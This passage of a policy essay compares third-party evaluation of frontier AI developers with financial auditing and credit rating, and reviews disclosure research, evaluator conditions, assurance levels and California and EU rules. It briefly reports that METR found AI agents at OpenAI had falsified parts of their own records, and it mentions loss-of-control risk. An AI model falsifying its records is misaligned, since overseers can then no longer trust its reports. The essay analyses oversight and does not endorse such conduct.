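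None of the AI developers has anything quite like the independent committee that hires a company's auditor. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will hear Transluce's disputes, could take on this job. The committee, rather than the managers whose work the assessors examine, would then choose the assessors and set their terms.

### When an auditor leaves

If a listed company and its auditor part, the SEC's rules work roughly as follows:

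1. Within four business days the company reports whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or lost the job.
2. It describes any serious disagreements over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit from the past two financial years and since, including those they resolved.
3. It asks the former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with this account, and files the letter publicly.
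4. If there were disagreements, it also states whether it has allowed the former auditor to discuss them freely with the next one.

Companies rarely report disagreements with their auditors, perhaps because there are few or because auditors prefer to leave quietly. The rule still makes it harder for a company to dismiss an auditor over an awkward finding and describe the change as routine, because the auditor can contradict the company's account in writing.

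A developer could promise the same thing in its contracts with evaluators. Under such a contract, if METR's second assessment of OpenAI never took place, OpenAI would have to explain why, and METR could reply publicly. This would reveal few trade secrets, since readers need to know what the dispute was about but not the confidential data behind it.

### How disclosure can make advice worse

METR, Transluce and others disclose much about their ties and limits, but Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) found that disclosure can backfire. In their experiment, described in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, students earned money for accurately guessing the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had examined the jars closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

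Advisers who had this conflict of interest suggested about $20 on average when they knew the guessers were unaware of it, and about $24 when the guessers knew. Guessers who learned of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. They guessed less accurately and earned less than those who had received no warning.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say. They may also feel that a warning gives them moral permission to be biased. The guessers had no good way to tell how much to discount the advice.

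Readers of METR's inquiry at OpenAI face that last problem. They can tell from METR's footnote about future investigations roughly which way the report might lean, but not how far. The students' behaviour isn't enough to conclude that METR should have left the footnote out, because the students gave anonymous advice about coins and had no reputation to lose, whereas other researchers scrutinise what METR publishes.

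In a later, more encouraging study, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Disclosure therefore seems most useful when an evaluator can still give up the tie that creates the conflict. For example, an evaluator could decline a consulting contract, but it can't easily give up access to the models it tests.

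### The evaluators' open letter

Evaluators have proposed their own rules. On September 18, 2026, the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want every leading developer to admit evaluators to examine serious incidents and its training, release and safeguard practices, as well as its models. By October the letter had more than 200 signatures, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

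Its first condition is independence. Developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the evaluator's findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and should disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. Most of this resembles the rules for financial auditors, who also may not charge fees that depend on the result. The condition still lets a developer pay its evaluator directly, so the weakness that Gujarat's pollution auditors had would remain.

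The second condition is that a developer should embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them tell the public where they disagree with one another or with the company's employees. Disagreements are useful to readers who can see the reasons for them. METR did some of this in November, when it reported that part of its own team disputed its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. But a company could exploit such disagreements, as governments do with conflicting verdicts on elections.

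The third condition is openness about methods, findings, access and the terms of the work, with the company's active help. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the signatories also want several groups of evaluators to have the same access as a company's own safety employees. METR has close to this level of access at Anthropic, but OpenAI's assessors do not.

No developer has yet met the condition on editorial control if it covers redactions. Even METR, which has the best terms, has to accept some redactions. A rule against all redactions would be unreasonable, since evaluators may see information that could help someone build a weapon. The signatories would have a stronger case if they asked for someone other than the developer to settle disputes over what counts as secret.

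### Four levels of assurance

A reader who learns that a developer "passed an audit" does not know whether the auditors spent four days examining one model or a year examining the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much to trust its conclusions.

| Level | What the auditors do | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
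| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | A baseline for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and consider the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
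| AAL-4 | Gather enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's November study of Anthropic may have come closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, at least on the one subject it covered, because METR could compare the company's private estimates with its public ones.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors list the assumptions behind a finding, and that the finding lapse once one of them stops being true. A developer that changed its model after an audit could then no longer cite the old result. This would have helped in Karachi, where RINA argued that conditions at the factory had changed since its audit.

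To protect auditors' independence, the paper proposes standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A body modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but should not have undue influence over the conclusions. In practice, it is hard to separate corrections from undue influence, as METR's edits to "emphasis" and "tone" at OpenAI showed.

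Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that the field is ready for audits and worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" puts "the cart before the horse". A financial auditor checks accounts against established accounting rules, but Cotra argues that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

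Her objection applies much more to certifying that a model is safe than to checking simple facts. An auditor doesn't need to settle any scientific question to establish whether a company ran the tests it promised or switched off a monitor. But even an auditor with complete access to an honest company may not know which evidence would show that a model is safe, so assurance levels don't solve this problem.

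### The industry's view, and the evaluators' secrets

Developers have described a smaller role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report on members' practices (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes a process in which a company's own teams assess a model's dangerous abilities and then the safeguards against them. Outsiders can confirm or supplement these assessments "where appropriate", and may bring expertise the company lacks or an independent method.

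This fairly describes how outsiders help a company that wants to get its assessments right, but it is less useful for an outsider who doubts the company. A company that decides when an outside assessment is appropriate can leave out the model or safeguard that most needs one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the company's practices as a whole and choose their own criteria, rather than confirm tests the company has selected.

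Developers and evaluators both have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, a position paper cited here as *Position* (2025), treats protecting both sets of secrets as a single problem. The most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, so their owners have good reason to restrict access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Evaluators have good reason to hide their test questions, because a developer that sees them could train its model to answer them well without making it any safer. A developer may also do this by accident if the questions end up in its training data.

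Embedding evaluators in a developer's systems makes it harder to keep their tests secret from the developer. METR's staff use Anthropic's laptops and work in its systems, and OpenAI runs the computers on which assessors question its models. In either case, the developer could presumably find the tests in its own logs. Technical methods might eventually let a test run without either side seeing the other's material. A simpler remedy is to keep some questions outside the company, change them often and limit by contract what the developer may do with its logs.

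Similarly, financial auditors tell a client which documents they need but vary what they check, so that staff can't prepare only the records that will be examined.

### What the law requires

Developers have so far admitted evaluators mostly by choice. The main public commitments differ a good deal in how far they bind anyone.

| Measure | Legal status in November 2026 | What it does about outside checks |
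|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |
| California's SB 53 | Law since 2025 | Developers publish their safety rules and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | The state certifies organisations that can verify AI systems |
| California's AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | The state keeps a register of AI auditors and sets standards for them |
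| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Signatories arrange outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions |

CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the Accord of September 29 commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to safety measures but has no formal means of enforcement. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that President Trump encouraged companies to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Who would pay the outsider, how much access it would get and to whom it would report remained open. A company could probably keep the promise with a short test of one model. Two weeks later about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote in an open letter that voluntary commitments were not enough.

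SB 53, California's main law on advanced AI, relies on developers to design and publish their own safety practices and on public bodies to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules, and reports that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315). The careers of people who worked on the report illustrate how small this field is. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to the California agency that handles emergencies.

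SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). It requires California's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations by January 1, 2028 (The Next Web, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). AB 1405 adds a register of auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The two laws determine who may call themselves a verifier or an auditor, but they don't require developers to hire one.

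In Europe, developers can use the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. The code gives evaluators "appropriate" access but does not closely define the term. Most large developers have signed, though Meta refused. Unlike the code, the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate models itself and restrict or withdraw them.

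A legal right to evaluate achieves little without enough access. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, which would undermine both SB 53 and the European rules. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its warning fits what METR found at OpenAI, where agents had falsified parts of their own records. Governments can also block access. CNA reports that until October the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

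### California's November recommendations

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to consider stricter rules. One proposal was to station a verification organisation inside each leading developer, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The agencies had until November 16 to respond. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that Newsom also sped up work on the existing laws, so the state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027.

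The 85-page answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, became public that week. The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the state's emergency office and four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. It recommends that the state set basic safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One aim is to keep auditors from providing "regulatory theater", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

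California would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. The organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their findings without redactions, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators would therefore see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report.

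Some of the other proposals would also help evaluators. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists stronger protection for whistleblowers, including contractors and former employees, and a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, instead of 15 days. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give outsiders some of the evidence that METR could obtain only from inside.

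The most important proposal for independence is more tentative. The report says the state should *consider* having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the work continues, according to CalMatters. Assignment by the state would remove much of that pressure. The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, to fund a public computing project, so developers would evidently still pay for their evaluations.

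None of this is binding unless the legislature, which returns on December 7, passes new laws. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down models.

### Licensed auditors and the rating agencies

A requirement to hire auditors would create a market for them, and critics fear it would work like the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks selling mortgage-backed bonds paid agencies such as Moody's to rate the bonds. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion, then hire the most favourable one. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

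Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating this mistake. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, has heard evaluators say they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

Licensing alone would not answer the critics. American regulators had recognised the main rating agencies since 1975, and many investors could hold only bonds that those agencies rated highly, so the agencies' approval was valuable even when their judgement was poor. More competition may not help either. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

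Supporters of a market point to financial audits instead. A commentary in Fortune (2026) backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require testing. It argues that independent verification would draw engineers and auditors into a new profession, and that its results would let insurers price risks they can't assess now. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster would want a strict auditor, and that might offset the developer's preference for a lenient one.

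Hadfield, one of the four experts California consulted, made a more detailed case in 2023 with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets", the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government takes away the licence of any whose standards fall. This could bring expertise into oversight much faster than a government agency could hire it.

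The plan depends on the government noticing when a private regulator is too lenient. With mortgages, the problem became clear only when millions of borrowers stopped paying, which was too late. AI catastrophes would be rare, so a lenient regulator might keep a clean record for years by luck. The government would therefore have to test the private regulators directly.

The critics' comparison is a strong argument against a market in which developers pick their verifiers, but not against every market, since random assignment and repeat checks made pollution auditors in Gujarat far more honest. Letting developers pick may be the hardest part to change politically. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a public board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but Congress weakened this to a study, and the SEC never introduced such a system.

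Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law demands it, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements prevent empty testing. Both could be right, since a law can force a reluctant developer to give evaluators access and still make a willing one less forthcoming.

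### Whether a finding should block a release

In June 2026 Amodei proposed a public regime in which a serious finding could block a model's release. Anthropic later suggested to California that a court make that decision.

The case for such a power is that a finding often comes when a company least wants to act on it. A developer that has spent heavily on a model and expects a rival to release one next week may accept an evaluator's warning and still put off the repair. Supervisors had documented many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses, but the bank still failed. Publicity can also come too late, because a developer can't take back a model that people have already copied.

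The case against giving evaluators a veto starts from the SEC's principle that an auditor should not act as the client's management. An evaluator that can stop a release also approves every release it lets through. If the model later causes harm, the developer can point out that the evaluator allowed the release, and the evaluator has a reason to play down evidence of its own mistake, which accountants call a self-review threat.

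A veto would also increase the pressure on the evaluator. A critical paragraph embarrasses a developer, but a blocked release could cost it billions of dollars, so it would fight much harder over who evaluates it and what counts as a serious finding. The evaluator might then hesitate to report a moderate problem, as some American bank examiners were reluctant to issue downgrades that automatically restricted a bank.

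An auditor can't stop a company from selling shares, but the SEC generally won't accept annual accounts unless the auditor has approved them without serious reservations. Most disputes therefore end before publication, when the company changes its accounts or the auditor leaves. The SEC's requirement gives an honest auditor a great deal of influence, but it also gives the company a strong reason to keep its auditor friendly. Andersen approved Enron's accounts until the company collapsed.

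California's November plan separates the roles more clearly. Verifiers would report their findings, and only state officials could order a model to stop. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court.

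An evaluator in such a system would still bear some responsibility, especially if officials usually followed its advice. But it would answer for the accuracy of its findings, not for the decision, which would also depend on matters outside its expertise, such as the harm a shutdown might do to hospitals that use the model. Requiring the evaluator's approval before every release would tie it much more closely to the outcome.

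California's high threshold for a shutdown would protect developers from hasty orders, but few findings that evaluators have published so far would meet it. METR's complaint that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, for example, did not show that a catastrophe was near. Officials would need a milder power for these cases, such as the power to order a developer to supply the missing evidence by a certain date.
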